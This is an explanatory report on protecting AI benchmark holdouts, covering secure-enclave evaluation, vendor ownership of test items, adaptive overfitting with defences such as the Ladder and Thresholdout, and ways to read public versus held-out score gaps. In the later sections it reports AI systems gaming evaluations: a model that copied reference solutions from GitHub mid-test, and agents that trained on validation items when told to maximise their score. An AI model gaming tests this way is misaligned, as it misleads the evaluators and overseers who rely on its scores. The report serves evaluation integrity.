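The data's owner also needs to know which program is running. The chip produces an attestation report, a signed list of hashes of the software it has loaded, from the lowest-level system code to the application. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer put into it, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The owner compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends the data only if they all match. The owner also supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so nobody can pass off an old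 report as a new one.

A matching hash shows that a particular program is running, but it shows what the program does only if outsiders can rebuild the program from its public source code and get an identical file.

All this protects one customer from a cloud company. A benchmark run has two customers in the same enclave, the vendor and the organiser, and each needs protection from the other. Reading all the code would let both check that none of it sends secrets out, but the vendor's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and the organiser may want to hide how it marks answers.

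Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. A checking program then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Hidden code might be allowed to multiply two matrices but not to open a network connection. The organiser can't see what the vendor's hidden code calculates, but knows that it can't send the questions out.

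### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first use of this method with a vendor's real proprietary model and other organisations' real secret prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI) then ran a second evaluation with its own prompts, which were designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

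AILuminate already had a large holdout. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* reports that version 1.0 had 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones. For the pilot, MLCommons provided a selection of prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

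Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in steps:

1. The vendor and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can turn the enclave off but has no other special powers. The pilot used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip, both of which support enclaves.
2. Each party requests an attestation report and checks the hashes.
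3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a dummy model or invented prompts in the right format.
4. Each party uploads its real material and code through an encrypted connection. Google's side uploads the weights, and the evaluator uploads the prompts.
5. Each reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves the run.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the output to whoever the parties have agreed should get it.

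In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter that summarises AVERI's own account of the pilot, states that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. It also quotes AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, as saying AVERI took no payment for the work. The partners published no safety score, and the technical report does not give the number of prompts, so outsiders can assess the procedure but not the resulting measurement.

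The technical report doesn't give a price either. It puts an enclave's computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of the H100, not from the pilot. Staff time is the larger cost, especially for legal agreements and code review. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gives timings for a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The rehearsal used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of that time. The rehearsal involved no real secrets, so a real evaluation should need much more review.

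The 2026 pilot fell short of the design in several ways, most of which the technical report acknowledges.

| What the design requires | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| The parties can read all the code, or a program checks the hidden parts against the approved list | Gemini needed some proprietary Google code that the parties could neither fully inspect nor check in this way; AVERI knew this and accepted it |
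| Outsiders can rebuild the system software and get the same hash | The operating system's source is open, but each build needs private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it |
| Each party verifies the attestation report without relying on a central service | Google's own services signed and verified the report |
| The cloud company has no reason to collude against either party | The cloud company was Google, which also owned the model |

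Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a somewhat weaker claim. The setup made it very unlikely that the prompts would leak into Google's logs by accident, which is a real improvement over relying on a contract. AVERI still had to trust Google not to steal the prompts deliberately, though theft would have required something like malicious code in the unchecked part or a false attestation, either of which is much harder to arrange and to excuse than a forgotten log file.

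Using a different cloud company would remove some of that dependence. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, with Microsoft and Nvidia verifying the attestation, so this is feasible at least on a small scale. The hardware would still pose some risk, because researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves, for example through side channels such as the timing of operations.

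The method also has to work for bigger models. The pilot used Flash-Lite, which Google described as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and which had been on general release for about a year. It ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many chips with encrypted links between them, and Trask and colleagues name support for this as their next milestone. The team behind the 2024 rehearsal had warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model.

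### What an enclave does not prove

An attestation report identifies the software in the enclave but doesn't show that the vendor sells the same model to its customers. A vendor could upload a version with extra safety training, or let the model spend longer on each question than customers' budgets allow. Even with identical weights, the product may have filters and hidden instructions that the tested version lacks, and these can change a safety score substantially.

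The organiser can check for this by sending the same non-secret items to the enclave and to the public API, using an ordinary customer account for the API. Suppose the enclave version solves 80% of 500 items and the public version 70%. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/500), or 2.7 points, so a 10-point difference is very unlikely to be chance. The vendor would then have to explain which settings differ. Similar scores are less conclusive, because two different versions of a model can easily score about the same.

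Testing through an ordinary customer account gives the best evidence about the product on sale, but it exposes the items to the vendor. An enclave keeps the items secret, but it tests whatever model the vendor uploads, which may differ from that product. Organisers who can use both should run most of the holdout in an enclave and a small, expendable set of similar secret items through the public API.

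An enclave also protects items only from the moment they enter it. If a vendor obtained them earlier, or trained on paraphrases, the attestation report will look the same. The method does not suit tests of agents that need the live web, because they have to send search queries out of the enclave, and those queries may contain the question.

### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

Some vendors have the items before any test begins because they paid for them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for all but 50 of these, for which it was to receive only the statements.

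Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about these arrangements. Epoch AI's agreement allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have done so more systematically. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not yet who owned the problems or that OpenAI held most of the solutions.

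Epoch AI's defence is partly that problems of this quality are expensive. It had approached several potential funders before OpenAI supplied the funding and some technical expertise. It also kept the right to test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't show that it trained on them, and a vendor has honest uses for hard problems, such as tracking its own progress.

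The objections are still serious. Contributors could not take OpenAI's role into account when they decided whether to help. Outsiders can't check what a vendor does with problems it owns. The arrangement was also unequal, because OpenAI could study the questions and answers in advance, while Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, including rival vendors.

The 50 problems only partly fix this. OpenAI can't train on solutions it has never received, so a much lower score on these problems than on the other 250 would be a warning sign. But OpenAI can ask mathematicians or its own models to solve them. Any vendor can do the same once its model has been tested through its API, because it has then seen the questions too. OpenAI's remaining advantage is that it can start before the first test.

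Epoch AI has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Disclosure lets readers treat a funder's scores with more caution, but the funder still has the benchmark problems. An organiser that accepts a vendor's money would do better to keep ownership, give the funder only the public split, and publish the terms before the first score. AITE will need a similar rule if a company joins as both a data provider and a model provider, because its model would be tested on the company's own data.

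## Limiting how much the scores give away

Every score the organiser returns reveals a little about the answer key. A vendor that collects enough scores can fit its system to the hidden items without ever seeing them, which is called adaptive overfitting. A secure enclave doesn't prevent this, because the score has to leave the enclave.

### What 400 random answer sheets reveal

Suppose a holdout has 1,000 yes/no items, and the organiser returns an exact score for every set of answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sheets of random answers. Each sheet has about 500 right answers, with a standard deviation of 16. A sheet with 484 right answers is as useful as one with 516, because reversing all its answers makes 516 of them right. The attacker reverses every sheet that scored below half, then makes a final sheet from the majority answer to each item.

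After the reversals, the average sheet is right on about 51.3% of the items, since a normally distributed score lies 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average. On any one item, about 205 of the 400 sheets therefore have the right answer, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right unless chance wipes out that lead of five sheets, which is half a standard deviation. With k sheets and n items, the expected accuracy of the final sheet is

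Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)) = Φ(0.8 × √(400/1000)) ≈ 69%

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. On fresh items, the same method scores 50%. Simply submitting the best of the 400 sheets again would score about 55%, so most of the gain comes from combining many weak hints.

The attack works even if the vendor can't read the questions. A program can hash the text of each question to get a random-looking yes or no, using a different seed for each submission. The final program computes all 400 hashes and takes the vote. Tasks with open answers resist this, because random text almost never passes a programming test and the vendor learns nothing from a row of zeros. An organiser would also notice 400 submissions that all scored about 50%. A milder version is harder to notice because it looks like normal development. A team tries hundreds of changes to a prompt and keeps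 those that raise the score, some of which only happen to suit the items in the holdout.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse a variant in which the attacker discards the losing sheets instead of reversing them. They prove that the inflation still grows with √(k/n) if each reported score is accurate to within 1/√n. For 1,000 items, 1/√n is 3.2 percentage points, so rounding scores to whole percentages does not stop the attack. Rounding does stop a cruder attack, in which someone changes one answer at a time and watches whether the score goes up or down.

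### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one:

1. Before the first submission, the organiser sets a margin, for example 2 points.
2. The organiser scores each new submission on the whole holdout without publishing the result.
3. If the result beats the vendor's best published score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
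4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

If a vendor's best score is 70 and its next submission gets 71.5, the leaderboard still shows 70. A submission that gets 72.4 moves it to 72. After the first few, the random sheets in the attack would reveal little, because few would beat the best score by enough to change the published one.

The proof works by counting the different sets of feedback a vendor could receive. With a margin of 2 points, a score can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions the vendor makes. The vendor's entire feedback therefore fits in a short list of which submissions raised the score and to what level. Because there are relatively few such lists, the feedback could have led the vendor to build relatively few systems, and the holdout score is unlikely to be badly wrong for any of them. With a well-chosen margin, the error in the best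 published score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under exact scoring, the error can grow with √(k/n), so the Ladder's advantage is largest when there are many submissions. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n).

The guarantee assumes that the items are drawn independently from the population of tasks the benchmark is meant to represent. It covers only the best score so far. In its simplest form, with a separate Ladder for each competitor, it also assumes nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Extra accounts are not hard to disguise. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) documents a program from a 2026 contest that takes another entrant's shared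 model, adds a little random noise to its weights and repackages it as a new submission.

The bound is also very loose for holdouts of ordinary size. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the full formula guarantees only that the published score is within about 42 points of the true score at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With 100,000 items, the figure is still about 7 points.

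The Ladder does much better in tests than its worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Exact scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of the random sheets. They used a version with no preset margin, which requires each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, calculated item by item. They also reran 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, and the order of the top ten barely changed.

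An even stricter version seems to hinder developers little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents build models for eight machine-learning tasks and told them after each attempt only whether it beat their best so far. The agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The paper also gives a more useful error bound for this one-bit feedback. With 5,000 items, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the final score is within 4.7 points of the true value. With 500 items, the bound rises to 15 points.

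### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take another approach, which compares the holdout with data that the developer can see. In a benchmark, the public split would be the visible data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget B for the number of times the program may reveal a holdout score.
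2. For each submission, the program calculates the scores on the public split and the holdout, and adds random noise to the threshold.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, the program returns the public score. The developer learns only that the holdout score is close to it.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
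5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much any one record can affect a published result. If no single test item has much effect on the scores, a developer can't learn enough about particular items to fit a model to them.

With probability 1 − β, all m answers are within τ of the true scores, as long as fewer than B submissions have a public score that is wrong by more than τ/2. The holdout needs a number of items of the order of

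(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of submissions, m, appears only inside logarithms, so it can be very large if few submissions overfit the public split. The proof assumes that the holdout items are independent draws and that each item's score lies between 0 and 1. It assumes nothing about the visible data.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 holdout records with random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Their simulated analyst used the holdout to help choose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, then used it again to score the resulting classifier. The measured accuracy was over 63% with the ordinary holdout and close to 50% with Thresholdout. In a second test, Thresholdout still let the analyst find variables that did predict the label.

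The settings in that experiment were looser than the proof requires. For 100 submissions, accuracy within 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the proof require more than five million items. Dwork and colleagues write that these values are not intended for direct use.

Thresholdout also suits vendor benchmarks poorly. It returns the public score whenever the public and holdout scores roughly agree, so a vendor could gain almost 4 points by training on public items and still receive the higher score. With heavier training, every submission would use up some of the budget. The Ladder avoids both problems because it uses only the holdout.

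### How much overfitting happens in practice

Kaggle contests provide a good test of the theory. Kaggle gives entrants the test questions without the answers and randomly divides the questions into two parts. During the contest, it shows entrants their scores on one part (the live scores). It uses the other part for the final ranking and reveals those scores only at the end. If entrants fit their systems to the live scores, the live scores should be higher than the final ones.

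Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared live and final scores in 120 contests, most of which had at least a thousand submissions, and found little sign of overfitting to the live scores. The largest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its live scores were based on about 249,000 items. If one attacker had controlled all those submissions and the items had been yes/no questions, the majority vote could have raised the live score of random guessing from 50% to about 62%. The contest's actual live and final scores were almost equal, even among the top tenth of submissions. In other contests, the difference at the top was typically below 1 point, but in many of them it was larger than chance would explain, so entrants probably did overfit slightly.

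The main exceptions had problems with their test sets. One had only 90 live items, another had about 4,000 items from just seven people, and a third had not divided its items randomly. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a similar result for ImageNet, where models ranked in almost the same order on newly collected images after years of heavy use of the original test.

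Bertran and colleagues offer an explanation. They had an agent improve a model using exact validation scores, then gave a fresh agent a summary of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Without access to the validation set, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it at 38 of 41 points along the way. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens has little room for quirks of particular test items. But tuning can still overfit. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of automated tuning runs and usually only mild overfitting in the rest, but in some runs the tuned settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

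These results apply only partly to a few rich AI vendors. A Kaggle entrant who overfits to the live scores loses places in the final ranking, but a vendor usually faces no second test after publishing its launch score. AI holdouts also tend to be much smaller. The validation sets used by Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 items, while ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set has 120 tasks. A vendor can also afford far more experiments than a Kaggle team, especially if AI agents run them.

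The evidence suggests that access to items is more dangerous than access to scores. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation items and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents often did this by training on the validation items. I expect ordinary tuning to do little harm when a holdout has several thousand items and receives a few dozen submissions.

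Small holdouts are less reliable even without deliberate gaming. In the contest that Patel entered, with about 500 hidden reasoning puzzles, the submission with Patel's best final score, 86.0%, had a live score of 84.4%. A shared model that Patel used for comparison had a higher live score, 85.6%, but a lower final score, 83.2%.

Patel concludes that the shared model had overfitted the live items. It may have, but chance is enough to explain the result. All the scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests 250 items in each part. If so, the shared model was three items ahead on the live part and seven behind on the final part. The standard error of the difference between one system's live and final scores is about 3.2 points, more than either system's scores changed. Patel also reports a more convincing case of overfitting through scores. For one type of puzzle, entrants discussed a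 default guess that raised live scores and lowered final ones.

By ARC Prize's count, contestants had received roughly 10,000 scores on the 100 private tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI. They could have learned little by guessing at random, since each answer is a whole grid of colours. But picking the highest of so many scores risks rewarding luck. If 10,000 independent systems each had an even chance of solving each task, the luckiest would score about 69%. Real entries resemble each other and differ in ability, so the effect of luck must have been smaller, but nobody can measure it from those 100 tasks alone.

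### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A vendor that publishes only its best variant's score gains from luck even if it learns nothing from the other scores. Suppose it tests 27 variants on 500 items, and each has a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of each score is 2.05 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average 2 standard errors above the mean, so the vendor can expect to report about 74%.

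| Equal variants tested | Expected luck, 120 items | Expected luck, 500 items | Expected luck, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 6.4 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 10.5 points | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which reduces how much luck inflates the best score. If the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but the published score is still too high on average. The Ladder does not solve this problem, because a lucky result that clears the margin stays on the leaderboard.

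Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that its operators let some vendors test unreleased variants privately without publishing all the scores. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the main board before its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on the board for image tasks. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

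To see what a vendor could gain by hiding low scores, researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The uncertainty on each score was about 20 points, so the difference is noise, but a vendor allowed to hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though that gap may include a real difference in quality.

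The size of the advantage for 27 variants is less certain. The paper reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, though this doesn't affect the result with identical copies. The leaderboard's operators denied that it was unfair, saying every provider was welcome to submit more models for testing. Equal access would remove the advantage over rivals, but the published scores would still be too high.

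Testing many private variants gives a vendor more data to train on, as well as more chances at a lucky score. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of Arena prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited.

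They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before release, but recommend a public limit, for example three variants at a time per vendor, and permanent publication of every score. On 500 items, cutting the variants from 27 to three would reduce the expected gain from luck from 4.1 points to 1.7, but a vendor could test three more every month. Publishing every score works better, because a reader who sees 27 results between 66% and 74% can tell that the top one is partly luck.

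### What each limit costs honest developers

| Limit | What a vendor can still do | Cost to honest developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Enter through partners or other accounts | One configuration error can waste a slot |
| Coarse scores or a Ladder | Keep a lucky high score | Small real improvements don't show |
| Delayed results | Submit many variants in one batch | Slow debugging, and results that arrive after a launch |
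| No withdrawal of scores | Test privately on similar items first | Failed experiments stay public |
| One-time sealed exam | Benefit from luck on a small test | No feedback during development |

A cap is the easiest limit to enforce, but it has to be strict if the holdout is small. Even the 15 or so scores that NIST's face recognition limit allows in five years would let an attacker who submits random answer sheets reach about 55.5% on 500 yes/no items. A cap mainly hurts developers who make mistakes. An organiser can reduce this harm by offering unlimited runs on the public split, so that developers find formatting errors before they use up a scored submission, and by allowing a rerun that doesn't count towards the cap when the harness fails.

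Coarse scores should have steps of at least one standard error, or about 2 points for a system that solves 70% of 500 items, because smaller differences mean little. But near the top of a leaderboard, most real improvements may be smaller than that, and a developer could make several in a row without seeing its score change. A Ladder also hides how far a score has dropped. If a vendor's first score was 4 points too high by luck, its next model has to make up those 4 points and beat the margin before the reported score rises.

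Delaying results limits how often a vendor can react to them. It doesn't stop the majority-vote attack, which needs only two rounds, one for all the random sheets and one for the final vote, so a cap on submissions is needed as well. Quarterly results may suit a vendor that releases two models a year, but a small team that uses the benchmark to guide its work would have to wait months to learn whether an idea helped.

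A ban on withdrawing scores gives vendors no extra information about the test items if they would have seen their scores anyway. It makes selective reporting visible and discourages vendors from submitting dozens of variants. It may also discourage them from entering unusual or unfinished systems, since a poor result could damage a small company's reputation for years. Labelling these entries as experimental would reduce that risk, but vendors should have to choose the label before they see the score.

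The strictest option is to use each set of items only once. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed exam modelled on the international science olympiads. The organisers publish the rules, input format, computing limits and a hash of the encrypted tasks in advance, but keep even the types of task secret. Each team commits to one fixed submission before the exam. The organisers run every submission through the same harness, then publish the tasks, scoring code and results.

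Vendors can't adapt their models to the scores because no scores come back before the exam, and the limit of one entry per team prevents a vendor from choosing the luckiest of 27 entries. This works best when the organisers run the models themselves. A vendor that keeps its model on its own servers can promise not to change it during the exam, but the organisers can't fully verify this. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating some questions to detect changes, and reporting the results for such models separately as less certain.

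Their proposal has not yet had a trial run, and it would be expensive to repeat. Every exam needs new tasks, and the people who write them should not enter models in the same round. A small exam would also miss some abilities, so a vendor could win because the tasks happened to suit its model. For honest developers, the biggest drawback is the lack of feedback. They would need other benchmarks to guide their work between exams, and a team that made a simple formatting mistake might have to wait a year for another attempt.

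## Interpreting a gap between public and held-out scores

After the runs, the organiser has a public score and a holdout score for each system. A system trained on the public items should score higher on them than on the holdout items, though some kinds of gaming leave no gap. Clean systems can also show a gap, so a gap means little until the organiser compares it with those of other systems.

### From a 12-point gap to a 5-point excess

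Suppose a suspect system solves 82% of 500 public items and 70% of 500 held-out items. The organiser can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the gap and its standard error. The gap is 12 points, and the formula for sizing a holdout gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance alone would almost never produce it.
2. Compute the same gap for reference systems that cannot have seen the items, and subtract their average. Six reference systems have gaps of 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10 points, an average of 7. The holdout is evidently harder, and the suspect's excess is 5 points.
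3. Compare the excess with the spread of the reference gaps.
4. Check whether the excess comes from particular public items.
5. Look for innocent explanations of whatever remains.

The spread of the reference gaps is a better yardstick for the excess than the 2.7 points, because every system takes the same items. An unlucky draw of items affects them all, and the subtraction removes most of that effect. If the k reference gaps have a standard deviation of s, the gap of one more clean system should differ from their average with a standard error of

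s × √(1 + 1/k) = 1.8 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ 1.9 points

The excess of 5 points is about 2.6 standard errors. Two would be enough for 95% confidence with many references, but with only six the spread itself is uncertain and the threshold rises to about 2.6, so the suspect only just reaches it. If the reference gaps had been 2, 4, 7, 7, 9 and 13, the average would still be 7, but the standard error would be 4.2 and an excess of 5 would be unremarkable. An organiser who tests 20 clean systems should also expect about one to fall above or below the 95% limits by chance.

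A borderline result like this needs evidence from individual items. Before looking at the suspect's answers, the organiser searches the web for copies of the public items and finds 100 of the 500 posted with their answers. Judging by the references' results, a clean system as able as the suspect would solve about 73 of these and 312 of the other 400. The suspect solves 95 of the copied items and 315 of the others. Of its 25 extra correct answers, 22 are on the copied items, which puts its score on those items about five standard errors above the expected 73. This is strong evidence of memorisation. If the extra correct answers were spread evenly across all 500 items, they would be harder to interpret, since they could come from a formatting difference or from a leak of the whole public file.

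Faulty test items can also suggest that a system has seen the answers. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a programming task whose instructions lead to the name "Sample.app", while the hidden test accepts only "Sample" because the original programmer's fix removed the ending. A system that follows the instructions will fail, so one that passes may have seen the fix or guessed luckily. The researchers found 141 public tasks with requirements missing from the instructions. A system that passes most of the tasks whose missing requirements are hard to guess has probably seen the fixes.

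### Other causes of a gap

| Cause | What the organiser would see | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Harder holdout | Reference systems have a similar gap | Subtract the references' average gap |
| Different formatting | Correct answers that score zero, mostly in one part | Read failed answers from both parts, then rerun one part in the other's format |
| Wrong answer keys | Several strong systems give the same "wrong" answer | Ask experts to recheck those items in both parts |
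| Chance | The excess disappears on new items | Test on reserve items, since rerunning the old ones repeats the same draw |
| Looking up answers during the test | The public score falls when the system has no internet access | Rerun the public split offline |
| Memorised items | The excess comes mainly from items with copies in circulation | Reword the items or change their numbers |

Looking up answers can produce a large gap even if the training data was clean. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task public split. The model could not have found the start-ups' private code there, so a comparison with the commercial split would have shown a gap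 that looked like contamination.

### Rebuilt tests for ImageNet and GSM8K

Older public benchmarks have no holdout, but researchers can build one later by repeating the original procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for two image-classification tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on the 10,000 new images. On CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

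"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" divides the drop in accuracy from an old test to a new one into three parts: the effect of tuning models to the old test, a difference in difficulty, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 point. The better and mostly later models tended to lose less, and the ranking barely changed. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This suggests that tuning was not the main cause, since it should have made later models lose the most, as their developers had years of results on the old test to learn from.

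Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They reproduced the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. This result is weaker evidence than the ranking, because removing hard images raises scores whatever caused the drop.

An organiser who tested a single model would have found an 11-point gap and might have accused its developer of gaming. The CIFAR-10 results also show why reference systems should be about as capable as the suspect model. The best model in the published summary lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. If the weakest had been the reference, the best could have gained 9 points from memorised images and still have shown a smaller gap than the reference. If no reference has a similar score to the suspect, the organiser can fit a line to the references' public and held-out scores and measure how far the suspect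 falls below it.

Language models are more likely than image classifiers to have met test items in their training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitate the public benchmark GSM8K. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and the team matched them to the originals in number of steps and size of answers.

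The team then checked whether the two sets matched in three ways. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. Both are weak models, so the results from people are better evidence that the two sets are equally hard.

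In the final version of the paper, the worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. The standard error of such a gap is about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, especially as the Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size. A model with an inflated score could still have real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

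The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the public ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. An easy test limits what a holdout can detect, because a model that can solve 96% of new items can gain at most 4 points from memorising the public ones.

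They also calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with machine-generated feedback on reasoning steps, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it high probabilities and had almost no gap, although their open training data contained a few GSM8K problems. A probability test can support a finding of memorisation, but it is too unreliable to use alone.

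### Models trained on a known number of copies

In all these studies, researchers had to guess what the models had seen in training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data by training small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch. They mixed web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition mathematics problems.

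With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally contribute. The models had memorised the wording and learned no mathematics from it. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination.

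A model can train on a test several times and show no gap between its public and held-out scores. The models' probabilities were more sensitive to this training than their scores. After training on a single copy of the test, almost every model predicted the reference solutions better than a fitted curve predicted for any uncontaminated model, however large. An organiser can run this check only if the vendor reveals the model's probabilities.

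Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, also changes how much memorisation shows. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The public and held-out parts of a benchmark therefore need to be run at the same temperature. A public score that collapses at a higher temperature while the held-out score hardly moves would be a warning sign. The experiment can't show how memorisation and real ability combine in a large model, because the small models it tested could solve almost nothing without memorisation.

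### Results by split on SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues report scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on both the public and commercial splits of SWE-bench Pro. Scale's leaderboards for the benchmark showed a more recent pair of scores in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the commercial split.

| Model | Public split | Commercial split | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
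| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points | 3.5 points |

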